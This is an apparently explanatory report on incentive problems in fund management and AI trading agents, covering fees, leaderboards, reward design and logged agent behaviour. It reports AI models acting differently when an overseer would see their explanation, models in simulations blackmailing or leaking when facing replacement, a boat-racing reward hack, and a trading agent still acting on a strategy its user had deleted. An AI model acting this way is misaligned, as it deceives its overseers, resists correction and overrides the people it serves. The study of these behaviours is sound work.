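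Suppose the manager will receive 20% of the fund's value above $100 million at the end of the year. The fund is now worth $130 million, which would give him a fee of $6 million. If the fund fell 10%, his fee would drop to $3.4 million, a loss of 43%. He is therefore far more exposed to the fund than his client is, relative to what each has at stake, and he may choose safer investments than he would for his own account. Carpenter also found that giving the manager more options makes him reduce the fund's volatility. The reason is similar to that in this section's first example, where a larger percentage led to a smaller position.

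If the fund is worth $90 million instead, the manager has no fee to lose and earns nothing unless the fund gains more than 11%, so he has little to lose from a large bet. In Carpenter's model, the volatility he chooses rises without limit as the fund's value approaches zero. The danger from one-sided pay therefore depends on how the fund has done so far, and a client who checks the risk only when the fund is doing well may wrongly conclude that the manager is prudent.

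### Competing for investors' money

Even a manager who gets no share of the gains can have a one-sided incentive, because investors move money into funds that have recently done well. Suppose a $100 million fund charges 1% a year. Beating the market by 10 percentage points would attract $30 million of new money, and trailing it by 10 points would lead investors to withdraw $5 million. A bet with an even chance of either result adds nothing to the expected return, but it brings in $12.5 million of investors' money on average, worth $125,000 a year in fees.

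Keith Brown, Van Harlow and Laura Starks tested for such behaviour in *Of Tournaments and Temptations* (1996), using 334 growth-oriented mutual funds from 1976 to 1991. They treated each calendar year as a tournament and compared the volatility of each fund's returns before and after mid-year. Funds that were behind at that point tended to increase their volatility more than funds that were ahead. The effect grew stronger over the period, as the industry expanded and investors paid more attention to performance.

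In *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives* (1997), Judith Chevalier and Glenn Ellison used data from 1982 to 1992 to estimate how new investment in growth funds and growth-and-income funds responded to past returns. They then worked out which funds stood to gain from taking more risk late in the year and which from taking less. Comparing the funds' shareholdings in September and December, they found that funds changed the riskiness of their portfolios in the directions the estimated incentives favoured.

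Later work weakened the first of these findings. Jeffrey Busse reported in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2001) that the difference between leading and trailing funds disappeared when he measured volatility from daily instead of monthly returns. A fund's returns on successive days are often correlated, which can distort monthly estimates of its volatility. Chevalier and Ellison avoided this problem by comparing actual holdings, so their study is stronger evidence that managers respond to the competition for money.

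Alexander Kempf, Stefan Ruenzi and Tanja Thiele found in *Employment Risk, Compensation Incentives, and Managerial Risk Taking* (2009) that trailing managers tended to reduce risk relative to leading ones when losing their jobs was the stronger concern, as it was after market falls. When jobs were safer and higher pay mattered more, trailing managers took more risk. A client therefore can't predict a manager's behaviour from the fee contract alone.

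### Remedies and their limits

Most proposed reforms change when or how the manager collects the fee. The table applies four of them to the unskilled manager with the $100 million fund and a 10% chance of ruin each year. It assumes that gains stay in the fund and that the manager doesn't mind waiting for the fee.

| Arrangement | Expected earnings over five years |
|---|---|
| 20% of each year's gain | $9.6 million |
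| The same, with a high-water mark | $9.6 million |
| The same, with 10% of the fund his own money | $8.6 million |
| A single fee of 20% of the total gain after five years | $8.2 million |
| 20% of each year's gain, all repaid if the fund collapses | $7.8 million |

#### Deferred pay and clawbacks

*Deferred pay* makes the manager wait for the fee, while a *clawback* makes him return past fees after a later loss. The table shows why neither deters him much. Under either arrangement, he has a 41% chance of getting nothing, but he collects over $13 million if the fund survives. Noe and Young describe a trader who accepts a 5% chance of ruin each year to beat the market by 5%. Because the gains compound, a deferred bonus pays him 5.6% of the original fund if he survives five years, compared with 5% from five annual bonuses.

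Some banks have proposed paying bonuses in bonds that turn into shares if the bank gets into trouble, so that the employee loses money when the bank does. But a riskier bank must pay more interest on these bonds, and Noe and Young calculate that the extra interest offsets the expected loss.

A longer delay gives a collapse more time to occur. James Spindler argues that the delay must be long relative to an executive's time in the job to have much effect, and that writers on pay have largely ignored the drawbacks of these schemes. Clawbacks may also fail because the manager has already spent the money.

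#### High-water marks

A *high-water mark* allows a fee only when the fund exceeds its previous peak. Suppose a fund rises from $100 million to $120 million, falls back to $100 million and recovers to $120 million. Ignoring the effect of fees on the fund, the manager would collect $4 million for each rise without the mark, but only for the first rise with it. The mark has no effect on the unskilled manager in the table, because his fund reaches a new peak every year until it collapses.

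A high-water mark can also create a problem after losses. If the fund falls from its mark of $100 million to $80 million, the manager must gain 25% before he can earn another performance fee. He may take more risk to get there, put in less effort, or close the fund and open another with no losses to recover. *Effort, Risk and Walkaway Under High Water Mark Contracts* models these choices together with the investor's decision to leave. A manager who expects to collect fees for many years may instead reduce risk after losses to keep the fund open.

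#### The manager's own money

If the manager puts $10 million of his own into the $100 million fund, that money breaks even on average, like everyone else's. He still earns fees on the other $90 million, so the gamble remains profitable for him. A stake does more to deter a manager who dislikes risk, particularly if it is most of his savings. But Foster and Young point out that the manager can cancel his exposure through private derivatives trades unless the client can prevent them. With an AI agent, the customer would have to ask the provider to put up the stake.

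#### Benchmarks

Without a *benchmark*, such as a stock index, a performance fee rewards managers for general rises in the market. If the index gains 10%, a manager who holds it in a $100 million fund earns $2 million from a 20% fee. Subtracting the index return removes that payment, but the manager can then eliminate all risk to his fee by copying the index, even if the client would be better off with half the money in cash. When he has useful information, he uses it to adjust the index portfolio instead of the portfolio that would suit the client.

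Admati and Pfleiderer estimated that between 20% and 50% of the value of a manager's information can be lost in this way, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. They preferred to give the manager a share of the whole portfolio, so that he views its risk as the client does. In *Carrot and Stick*, however, Sotes-Paladino and Zapatero (2021) found that when the manager and client differ in their appetite for risk, a symmetric fee tied to a suitable benchmark can push the portfolio towards the risk the client wants, and the client can keep nearly all the value of the information.

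Chicago Booth describes research by Anil Kashyap and co-authors which found that benchmarks become less effective as incentives when everyone uses them. A benchmark also doesn't stop an imitator. Noe and Young's trader holds the index and also sells options, so he beats the index every year until he loses the fund.

### A score that unskilled managers cannot expect to raise

Investors often compare funds by the *Sharpe ratio*, the average return above the safe rate divided by the standard deviation of those returns. Managers can raise it without skill. Selling crash insurance produces steady gains, so the standard deviation looks small until a crash. A manager can also adjust risk during the year, such as by borrowing to take larger positions after a poor start.

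William Goetzmann, Jonathan Ingersoll, Matthew Spiegel and Ivo Welch designed an alternative in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-Proof Performance Measures* (2007). It is

Θ = 1/((1 − ρ)Δt) × ln[ (1/T) × Σ ((1 + rₜ)/(1 + fₜ))^(1 − ρ) ],

where rₜ is the fund's return in period t, fₜ is the safe return, T is the number of periods, Δt is the length of a period in years and ρ sets the penalty for risk. The sum runs over all the periods. Goetzmann and co-authors chose ρ so that a manager without information does best by holding the benchmark, and for a broad American stock index they used a value of about 3. The result is the extra return, with continuous compounding, that a riskless fund would need to earn to get the same score.

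Suppose a fund beats the safe rate by 5% in nine years out of ten and falls 45% behind it in the other. Its average return above the safe rate is zero. With ρ = 3, a ten-year record with one bad year scores −6.9% a year, while a fund that held only safe assets would score zero. The first fund scores lower because the power of 1 − ρ = −2 gives the bad year more than three times the weight of a typical year in the sum.

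A measure is "manipulation-proof" if a manager without information can't expect to improve the score by trading, but a high score can still be undeserved. If the bad year hasn't happened yet, the same fund scores 4.9% and ranks above the safe one. The measure uses only returns, so it can't detect a risk that hasn't affected them.

Basing the manager's fee on the score would bring back the original problem. Foster and Young contrast their result on pay with the existence of performance measures that managers can't manipulate. The one-year score of the fund above is 4.9% after a good year and −59.8% after a bad one, which averages −1.6%. If the client pays in proportion to the score but can't collect when it is negative, the average payment is based on 0.9 × 4.9%, or 4.4%, while the manager of the safe fund would earn nothing.

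### Leaderboards for trading agents

A leaderboard that ranks AI trading agents by return gives their developers a similar one-sided payoff. The top agent brings its developer publicity and customers. An agent that loses everything costs its developer only the starting stake, or nothing if the money is simulated.

Suppose a developer enters 20 agents and has each place an independent bet with a 10% chance of multiplying its money by ten and a 90% chance of losing it all. Each agent's expected return is zero. The chance that at least one wins is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, and the developer can advertise that agent. A customer who gives that agent $2,000 to trade the same way will probably lose it all.

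Long shots suit a short contest where only the winner gets attention, while a table that runs for years and highlights steady gains favours selling crash insurance. If the 20 agents each took the $100 million fund's 90-to-10 bet once a year, about 12 of them would have five good years in a row, and a table that removes closed accounts would show only those 12.

Using the manipulation-proof measure instead of return wouldn't solve this, because the surviving agents' records contain no losses. The organiser could keep failed agents in the table and rank each developer on the combined result of all its entries. Two winners among the 20 long shots would then only bring the developer back to its starting balance. But if 20 developers each entered one such agent, each would have only one result, and any winner would look just as good as before.

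## What takes the place of pay in an AI agent

A human manager reads the fee contract, works out what will pay best and acts on it. An AI agent has no money of its own, so a bonus affects its behavior only if its training or instructions make it matter. A manager can also respond to a new bonus the next morning, whereas a change to an agent's reward function doesn't affect its trading until the developer trains it again.

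Some of the theory therefore does not apply to AI agents, though hidden action and conflicting goals remain problems. Software does not need a salary to accept the job, and volatile pay does not hurt it, so the client need not balance incentives against the agent's dislike of risk. Rewards in training also cost nothing. Noe and Young's bank had to offer its risk manager a £1 million bonus to get £10,000 worth of careful work, whereas a developer can award a million points for the same work, provided the developer can detect whether the system did the work.

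### Four substitutes for pay

The developer sets the *reward function*, often before it knows who the customers will be, and training does not reward anything the function leaves out. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a system that OpenAI rewarded with points in a boat-racing video game. The system learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finished the race. Rewarding a forecaster with a proper score is safer, because the developer can check each forecast against the outcome.

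The *goal in the prompt* comes from the customer, and the platform may add its own through the system prompt. A customer who asks for the highest possible return this month is asking for a concentrated bet, even if she doesn't mean to. Some blockchain projects try to add something closer to pay. On Bittensor, for example, the operators of AI models stake tokens, earn more for useful answers and can lose their stake for bad ones. Phelps, in *From Social Brains to Agent Societies*, favours such schemes but acknowledges that the gains and losses mostly fall on the agent's operator. He suggests prompting agents to maximise tokens, but the tokens would then influence the agent only as another goal in the prompt.

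*Habits left by general training* come from the model's developer and from the people who rated its answers, few of whom had trading in mind. *Of Models and Tin Men* (Phelps and Ranson, 2023) reports that OpenAI used ratings from just 40 contractors for GPT-3.5. A model may be cautious, agreeable or inclined to favor famous companies even though no one chose those traits for managing a brokerage account.

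*Selection* occurs when the customer, the broker or the provider decides which model stays in use. It can distort trading even if no model responds to incentives. Suppose a provider tries ten versions of an agent for a year and keeps the one with the highest return. All ten have an expected return of 5%, but five have a volatility of 5% and five have a volatility of 20%. If their results are independent and normally distributed, one of the volatile versions will win about nine times in ten, so the provider will usually keep a riskier agent with no higher expected return.

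### A reward with no disaster in its data

A developer can use the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the safe rate divided by volatility, as a reward. Suppose a system learns from five years of monthly data how to divide an account between a stock index fund and selling insurance against the collapse of a foreign currency. Each month, the insurance has a 1% chance of losing 60% of the money behind it. There is a 55% chance (0.99⁶⁰) that no collapse occurs in the five years, in which case the data would contain none of these losses.

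| | Index fund | Currency insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return in the data | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Monthly volatility in the data | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| Ratio in the data | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Average monthly return, allowing for collapses | 0.6% | −0.1% |

Suppose also that the two returns are unrelated and that the system starts by dividing the money equally, which gives a ratio of 0.27. Moving to 60% insurance raises the ratio to 0.32, so the training algorithm adjusts the system's parameters in that direction. The adjustments continue until insurance makes up 93% of the account, where the ratio peaks at 0.52. A collapse would then cost the customer 56% of the account.

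The system ends up trading like an unskilled fund manager who sells options to earn fees, although nobody collects a fee or intends to deceive anyone. A heavier penalty for volatility would make the problem worse, because selling insurance has the steadier record. If the five years of data had included one collapse, selling insurance would have shown an average loss of 0.5% a month, and the system would have learned to avoid it. A single event in the data can therefore determine whether the same code and reward produce a system that sells insurance or one that avoids it.

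The developer can add simulated collapses to the training data but then has to decide how often they happen. Selling the insurance breaks even when a collapse happens about once every ten years. An agent trained on one collapse every eight years learns to avoid selling it, while an agent trained on one every twenty years still puts more than a quarter of the account into it. If the developer's assumption is wrong, the customer bears the loss and may never learn that an assumption was made.

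### The reward function as an incomplete contract

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that such gaps are routine and largely unavoidable, for the same reasons as gaps in contracts between people. A complete contract would state what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance. The parties cannot think of every circumstance, drafting takes time, and courts cannot verify some of the facts that matter. Developers also miss some circumstances, limit the effort they put into design, and do not know how to teach an agent some goals. Both contracting parties and developers may leave a gap on purpose and plan to fill it when they know more.

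The comparison suggests capping the reward. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that rewarding an easily measured task draws effort away from tasks that are hard to measure, so a weaker reward can be better. They gave the example of teachers who are paid by test scores and neglect creative problem-solving. In the currency example, the ratio is easy to measure, but exposure to a disaster outside the data is not. If the developer caps the reward at a ratio of 0.20, the system gains nothing by putting more than 29% of the account into insurance. Without the cap, that limit was 93%. But the cap also removes the reward for genuine improvements above 0.20.

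Another remedy from contract theory is to sell the business to the agent, who then bears all the consequences of its decisions. According to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, the equivalent for an AI system is a reward that covers the wider results of its work as well as the assigned task. For instance, an agent trading for a chip maker's employee would count her salary and pension as well as her trading account, so it would buy fewer chip shares. The developer would need to know much more about her than a trading record shows.

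People also fill gaps in their contracts. If a worker is paid for each box he carries and someone puts a vase in his path, he walks around it even though his contract has no term about vases, because he might otherwise have to pay for the damage, lose the job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks the vase over. This contrast, drawn in 2018, is weaker for language models, which are trained on a great deal of text about what people expect of brokers. A model may supply a missing term such as "don't put everything in one stock". But the customer cannot count on it, since the models in the working paper cited at the start of this report recommended concentrated portfolios when asked for a general strategy.

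The comparison between reward and pay is weaker on where goals come from, because a reward function helps create a system's goals, while an employee already has goals before signing a contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge this difference but argue that a conflict still arises when the stated reward departs from what people value. They call a system "weakly strategic" if it does well on its own reward while leaving people worse off. The currency trader fits that description even though it has no plan to harm its customer.

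### Whether agency models transfer to AI

The economist Robin Hanson argues that anyone who says AI agents differ radically from the agents economists have studied must make the case for it. There are substantial reasons to think they do. Most agency models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take and is unsure only which one it took, but much of the concern about advanced AI is about harmful actions nobody has thought of. An economist can add an unforeseen action to a model, but the harm then follows directly from the assumption, so the model is little help in estimating how likely that harm is. Few models have an agent that reasons better than its principal, and most assume that courts will enforce the contract. A small change in the assumptions can also reverse the models' results.

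Most of these objections are stronger against predictions of catastrophe than against the analysis of a brokerage account. A broker's software accepts a limited list of orders, and a court can enforce a contract against the company that supplies the agent. The clients in Foster and Young's model also understood less than their managers did, yet the theory still produced a clear result about the managers' fees. Even here, though, the results can be brittle. A larger share of the profit gave a human manager no extra reason to do research when he could take any position, but it did once the client capped his positions. Applying such a result to an AI agent requires checking that the assumption behind it still holds.

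Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue for using principal-agent theory when one language model supervises others. The supervisor splits up a task, assigns the parts and combines the answers. It does not see everything the other models read, because each model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. It also cannot interpret their parameters and may not receive their reasoning. Checking every step would defeat most of the purpose of delegating.

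In a trading system, a research model might read 40 company filings and send the portfolio model a 200-word summary that omits a lawsuit. The portfolio model then buys the shares without knowing about the lawsuit. This is hidden information, as Rauba and colleagues say, but principal-agent theory also requires conflicting goals. Their evidence for such conflict comes largely from simulations in which models faced replacement or a clash of goals, and some responded with blackmail or leaks. These simulations show that models can act against a principal under those conditions. A model that summarises filings may face neither condition, and may have left out the lawsuit because it ran out of space.

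Unlike an employer, the supervisor can investigate the omission by running an identical copy of the research model on the same filings with a 2,000-word limit. If the lawsuit then appears in the summary, lack of space probably caused the omission, and a reward for honesty would not have helped. If it is still missing, the supervisor can change the instructions or ask about lawsuits directly.

Rauba and colleagues also match two kinds of deception to the standard terms. A model that breaks its instructions when no one is watching is a case of moral hazard, and one that behaves well until people trust it is a case of adverse selection. They admit that the second match is awkward, because adverse selection depends on what an agent knows before it signs a contract, and a language model signs none. They treat the model's public release as the nearest equivalent to signing. For a trading customer,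 the equivalent would be connecting the model to her account.

Rauba and colleagues respond to the objection that language models are not rational by arguing that developers train them to optimise objectives, so the assumption of rationality may suit them better than it suits people. The evidence on this is mixed. In the delegation game described in the section on reputation, a model told to maximise its fees bluffed only 72% of the time in situations where it should always have bluffed. Rauba and colleagues recommend incentive schemes, reputation systems and tournaments, but leave open what a contract with a language model would look like. Until someone settles that, principal-agent theory is more useful for finding where information is hidden than for setting a reward.

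### Testing for goals the customer did not supply

Phelps and Ranson ran an early test of whether language models override the people they serve. They told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as shopping assistants in a customer's best interests and also to represent a company. In one scenario the company was Shell, and the prompt described at length a commitment to its profits and to fossil fuels. The customer preferred an electric car and had to choose between a Tesla and a petrol Porsche. They also told the model who would see its explanation: the customer, Shell, both or neither. They ran each combination of two models, two scenarios, these four audience conditions and two randomness settings 30 times, for a total of 960 trials.

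GPT-4 chose the Porsche in 233 of 240 trials. GPT-3.5 chose it in 68% of its recorded answers when Shell would see the explanation, but in only 2 of 92 when Shell would not. Another 28 answers from the latter condition are missing from the results. This resembles an employee working harder for whichever boss is watching, but the experiment does not show why the difference arose.

The prompt stated the company's goal, so the car scenario shows which of two instructions prevailed, not what the models would have done without the Shell text. The other scenario, in which a customer wanted to rent a Nazi propaganda film but would accept a romantic comedy, came closer to testing a trained habit. Both models chose the comedy in every recorded answer, but the prompt had told them to follow OpenAI's ethical guidelines. Both models are also several generations old, so the results provide little evidence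 about agents now trading.

#### Risk attitudes

Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, looked for an attitude to risk that models might have without being given one in a prompt. They gave six models and 100 people three tasks: steering a drone in uncertain wind, deciding how urgently patients needed care, and choosing an investment portfolio. Each participant rated how risky the situation was before choosing an action. Separating these steps can help distinguish a trader who buys a volatile share because they misjudged the danger from one who saw the danger and accepted it. For each level of perceived risk, Sun and colleagues estimated the expected action on a scale from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (most aggressive), then averaged these estimates into one score per task.

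Most models were consistent when they repeated the same task. In the investment task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always made the same choice at a given level of perceived risk, while Gemini 3 Pro made its most common choice 70% of the time. Five of the six models kept the same order from most cautious to most aggressive across the three tasks, but Grok 4 was the most aggressive in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. The models did not keep a consistent order in how sharply they reacted to rising risk.

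If the order were random, the chance of five models ranking the same way in all three tasks would be 1 in 14,400. Sun and colleagues left out Grok 4 after seeing the results, but even if they could have left out any one model, the chance would be at most 1 in 2,400, so coincidence is unlikely. The shared response format is a more plausible explanation. The lower options were the cautious ones in every task, so a model that tends to pick low numbers would look cautious in all three. Reversing the scale in one task would test this.

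If the models' attitudes toward risk are real, the choice of model can change how much risk a customer takes, even when the instructions are the same. The models' attitudes also covered a narrower range than people's, so a very cautious customer may find that no model is as cautious as she is unless she states her limits.

#### Feedback about risk

In *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, Xue (2026) tested whether reports on past trades change what a model tries to do next. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, made 52 weekly decisions about an American stock index, bitcoin and ether, using past prices. A separate program reduced or blocked any position that broke the risk limits. In one version, the next prompt included an accurate report of these interventions, rejected orders and trading costs. In another, the report had the same layout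 but false figures, and in a third the model received no report.

The comparison with false reports matters because any page of warnings might make a model trade less. Xue measured the gap between each proposed portfolio and the version the risk program allowed. If the limit is 35% and a model proposes 50% in bitcoin, 30% in ether and 20% in the index, the program cuts bitcoin by 15 percentage points and the gap is 0.15. A model that learns from accurate reports should propose portfolios with smaller gaps.

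Accurate reports brought some models' proposals closer to the limits and raised other models' returns, but in some cases a model earned more with false reports or none. Each of the 15 combinations of model and report had only one run, over a single year, so luck could account for much of the difference in returns. Xue also found that false reports could make models too cautious. The reports carried no reward or penalty, and the models responded to them as information. This makes feedback easy to use, but it also means that anyone who can alter the reports can alter the trading.

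### Giving the agent a goal other than one's own

In some markets, a client does better if its agent has goals that differ from its own, because rivals respond to what the agent does. Economists call this *strategic delegation*. In Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd's 1987 model, the owners of competing firms reward their managers for sales as well as profit. Each owner wants its manager to produce more so that the rival cuts back.

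In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) study users who each enter their costs or values into a learning agent. The agents then compete many times, and each learns to do almost as well as the best single action would have done in hindsight. Although each agent serves its own user, a user may gain by misreporting to it, because what she reports also changes what the rival's agent learns.

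Their example of two competing producers applies equally to two investors, Clara and David, who regularly sell shares in a thin market. The price is $120 minus $1 for every thousand shares they sell in total, and each values an unsold share at $60. If an agent's user reports a value of x and the rival reports y, the agent learns to sell (120 + y − 2x)/3 thousand shares.

| Value Clara reports | Value David reports | Clara sells | David sells | Price | Clara's gain | David's gain |
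|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $60 | 20,000 | 20,000 | $80 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| $45 | $60 | 30,000 | 15,000 | $75 | $450,000 | $225,000 |
| $48 | $48 | 24,000 | 24,000 | $72 | $288,000 | $288,000 |

Clara tells her agent that she values a share at only $45, which makes it sell more than is good for her at David's current level of sales. The price falls, and David's agent learns to sell less in response, which more than makes up for her loss. Her agent would not have found this strategy by itself, because it treats David's sales as fixed. But David has the same incentive to misreport. When both choose their best false report, each reports $48 and ends up $112,000 worse off than if both had been honest.

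The false report also creates a risk that the example leaves out. If the price suddenly dropped to $50, Clara's agent would keep selling shares that are worth $60 to her.

#### Second-price auctions

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A person bidding for herself can do no better than bid what the item is worth to her. But Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, found that if a learning agent bids for her, she can gain by lying to it about that value.

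Suppose an item in a second-price auction is worth 40 cents to one bidder and 50 cents to her rival. If both tell their agents their true values, her agent almost always loses. If she tells hers that the item is worth $1, it soon learns to bid above 50 cents every time. The rival's agent then loses no matter what it bids, so a bid of 50 cents does no better than a bid of 10 cents, and its bids stay spread out below 50 cents. In Kolumbus and Nisan's simulation, the winner paid about 27 cents on average. She gains about 13 cents an auction by lying, and the item keeps going to the person who values it less.

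The lie can backfire if the rival exaggerates too. If he reported 90 cents, his agent's bids would spread up to that level and average more than 45 cents, so she would win auctions but lose money. In first-price auctions, where winners pay their own bids, Kolumbus and Nisan found that users do best by telling their agents the truth. Their proof covers a broad class of learning methods but assumes that the pattern of bids settles down.

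The seller can lose even more if the users can pay each other. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) shows that such payments can keep bids low in a second-price auction and may reduce the seller's revenue to zero.

These results apply to algorithms that keep adjusting to what would have worked best in the past. A language model that reads the news and places a few orders a week may not adjust in that way, and a rival's agent may not respond to it. A customer can also gain from giving her own agent a false goal only if her trades are large enough to affect what others do. A customer with $2,000 in widely traded shares has no such effect, so she has nothing to gain from it.

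## From the client's instructions to the orders placed

A customer can get trades she didn't want even if she states her goal honestly and the model has no goal of its own. She types a request and chooses some settings. Software combines these with market data and the platform's own instructions into a prompt, and the model proposes a trade. More software checks the proposal and sends it as an order, which the market fills at some price. The *operating layer* is everything around the model in this chain: the settings, the displayed data and the code that handles orders.

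*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 studies in which language-model agents traded in backtests, simulations or live markets. Only 47 of the studies reported transaction costs, and only 47 reported how orders were executed.

### Two fleets of trading agents

DX Research Group, a laboratory that builds trading agents, logged every step in two of its own systems, from the client's instructions to the orders placed. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agents behaved between February and August 2026. The group was judging systems it had built and has published only summary data for the second, but it reports losses in both and has withdrawn three of its earlier findings.

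The first system, DX Terminal Pro, ran for 21 days from 26 February. Users funded 3,505 accounts with real ether, a cryptocurrency. Their agents, all copies of a single Qwen model, traded 12 memecoins, which are tokens with no business behind them. About every five minutes, each agent had to buy, sell or do nothing. Users could change their instructions, pause the agent or withdraw uninvested money, but they could not pick trades. Each trade cost 2.3%, so a token had to rise about 4.8% between purchase and sale to break even.

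In the second system, DXAP, users created between 500 and 599 agents, depending on the counting method, of which 91 to 117 were active at a time. The records cover 8 June to 15 August. The agents traded *perpetual futures* on the cryptocurrency exchange Hyperliquid. These contracts follow an asset's price and never expire. Regular "funding" payments between buyers and sellers keep the contract's price close to the asset's. Traders can bet on a rise or a fall, and can take a position several times larger than the money they put behind it. That multiple is called *leverage*. At five times leverage, $1,000 supports a $5,000 position, and a 2% move in the wrong direction loses $100, a tenth of the money behind it. If losses use up most of that money, the exchange closes the position, which is called liquidation.

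Most fills (completed orders) in the second fleet were on paper accounts, which started with $10,000 of pretend money and traded at live prices. Only six of the 19 users in the real-money group had real fills, for a total of 5,035. The paper accounts paid no funding, their orders never moved the price, and the simulation liquidated losing positions later than Hyperliquid would have. The same trades with real money could therefore have ended in more liquidations.

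### What the client writes and sets

Both systems offered five settings, each from 1 to 5: how often to trade, how much risk to take, how large to make each trade, how long to hold and how widely to diversify. Users could also describe a strategy in their own words and give it a priority and an expiry date.

The text and the settings can conflict, for example if a user chooses the lowest trading frequency and then writes that the agent should seize every opportunity. In Terminal Pro, agents mostly followed the settings. At the lowest activity setting, agents with insistent text traded on 3.95% of their turns, compared with 1.51% otherwise. The text more than doubled their trading, but they still traded far less than agents at the highest setting, which traded on 16.8% of turns. In DXAP, agents often followed the text and traded far more than the frequency setting called for. A user who moved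 the same text and settings from one system to the other could therefore get the opposite result.

Even the designers may not have expected the outcome in Terminal Pro. Their earlier paper on the system, *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), says that the prompt ranked high-priority text above the settings.

Terminal Pro users who gave exit conditions or asked for specific changes in settings made a profit 4.2 times as often as those who asked the agent to outperform or pick winners. Of the 87 owners who used only the settings and written strategies and never chatted with the agent, 41% made a profit, compared with 16.2% of all accounts. Users chose how to give instructions, though, and those who write precise ones may also have better strategies.

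An agent doesn't always change how it trades when its user changes its instructions. One DXAP agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its user had deleted, and it was still citing that strategy three weeks later. Barton and colleagues attribute this to the agent's memory, a file of notes carried from one turn to the next. A customer would see the new instructions and have no reason to suspect that the agent was still using the old ones. Agents that wrote to memory more often also tended to earn less, although losing agents may have had more to write about.

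### What the model is shown

The order of the paragraphs in a prompt can change what an agent does. In tests before Terminal Pro's launch, the model cited fees in 3% of its reasoning when the sentence "Every trade costs 2.3% in fees" was in the eighth paragraph, and in 74% when the designers moved it to the first. The fee then had too much influence, and was the leading reason for nearly a third of decisions not to trade. The designers reduced this to less than a tenth by mentioning the fee alongside the tokens' typical daily price moves of 10% to 50%. Without that change, a user who had asked for active trading could have had an agent that rarely traded.

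A model can also treat the numbers in a prompt as strict rules. The designers gave each activity level a rough minimum for how often the agent should do nothing, and the model treated these minimums as targets. Agents at the highest activity level then traded on only 8.3% of turns, less than the 10.7% at the middle level. The model also read "allocate up to 33%" as an instruction to put a third of the money in each token. Some agents kept trading to restore those proportions as prices moved, and paid a fee on every trade.

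A model can also misinterpret a correct fact because of the order in which the prompt presents information. Terminal Pro periodically eliminated its smallest token and compensated the holders. In testing, the prompt described the token's price crash before the compensation, and agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours, although holding could have paid better. After the designers put the compensation first, the share of its money that the affected test group invested rose from 42.9% to 78.0%. The agents had sold to avoid a loss, as their users presumably wanted, but had misunderstood what they would receive if they held.

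Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* reports a similar problem from tests for Alpha Arena, a trading contest the company runs. Early prompts listed prices from newest to oldest. Several models read them in the opposite order despite explicit notes about the ordering, so a rising price would have looked like a falling one. Some models also became indecisive when the prompt used "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same thing.

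#### A list of nine names

DXAP agents could choose from about 100 contracts, but their prompt listed only nine: the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three most heavily traded. These nine accounted for 46.5% of new positions, compared with the 8.9% expected from random choice. The agents might have chosen contracts with large price moves anyway, so this difference alone doesn't prove that the list influenced them.

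To test that, Barton and colleagues compared assets on either side of the cutoff. The third-biggest gainer appeared on the list and the fourth did not, though the two were usually similar. Agents chose the third 290 times and the fourth 160 times. After allowing for the general decline in choices from one rank to the next, they estimated that agents chose assets just inside the list 1.75 times as often as those just outside it, with an uncertainty range of 1.49 to 2.06. This is the clearest evidence in either fleet that the operating layer caused a trading decision. A user who asked for the best opportunity on the exchange got a choice biased towards nine listed assets, and could not have detected the bias from the resulting trade.

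The financial effect of the list is less clear. Barton and colleagues estimate that its influence cost the whole fleet between nothing and $17,000. The agents did tend to chase recent gains. On average, the price had risen 1.37% in the four hours before they entered a position and fell 0.07% in the next four, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

In another test, the same group gave several models reconstructed market data and rotated the token names, using 383 names. The models chose tokens with animal names more often than others, even when their explanations cited the market data. A client who read only those explanations would have missed the bias.

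### How much the agent risks

Each step up on DXAP's risk setting raised leverage by 0.425 on average, so moving from the lowest setting to the highest added only about 1.7, for example from 4 times to 5.7 times. A user who chose the lowest setting may have expected a much safer account. Users who wrote a specific leverage in their instructions had more influence, because agents generally followed the number.

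Leverage did not vary with the asset's risk. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six equal groups by how much the asset's price had been moving from hour to hour. Median leverage was five times in every group.

| | Calmest sixth | Most volatile sixth |
|---|---|---|
| Typical hourly price move | 0.31% | 1.75% |
| Median leverage | 5 times | 5 times |
| Hourly move as a share of the money behind the position | 1.5% | 8.8% |
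| Median position size | $3,500 | $5,000 |
| Positions liquidated | 0.7% | 4.3% |
| Median return | −0.11% | −0.98% |

The most volatile assets moved 5.7 times as much as the calmest, so an agent switching from the calmest to the most volatile would have had to cut its leverage from 5 to about 0.9 to keep the same hourly risk. Agents did not make this adjustment, so the switch exposed a user to nearly six times the risk at the same risk setting. This could happen even if the agent was not seeking more risk, because the setting did not define risk as the amount the user might lose. In practice it was little more than a preference for a certain leverage.

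Most liquidations occurred among agents that used a *momentum* strategy (buying what has been rising) and were set to trade as often as possible. These agents held roughly 11% of the positions but had 128 of the 205 liquidations. Momentum agents with lower frequency settings had none in 411 positions. The frequency setting therefore strongly predicted liquidation, even though users had a separate setting for risk. But users who chose the highest frequency may have differed in other ways, so lowering it might not have prevented the losses.

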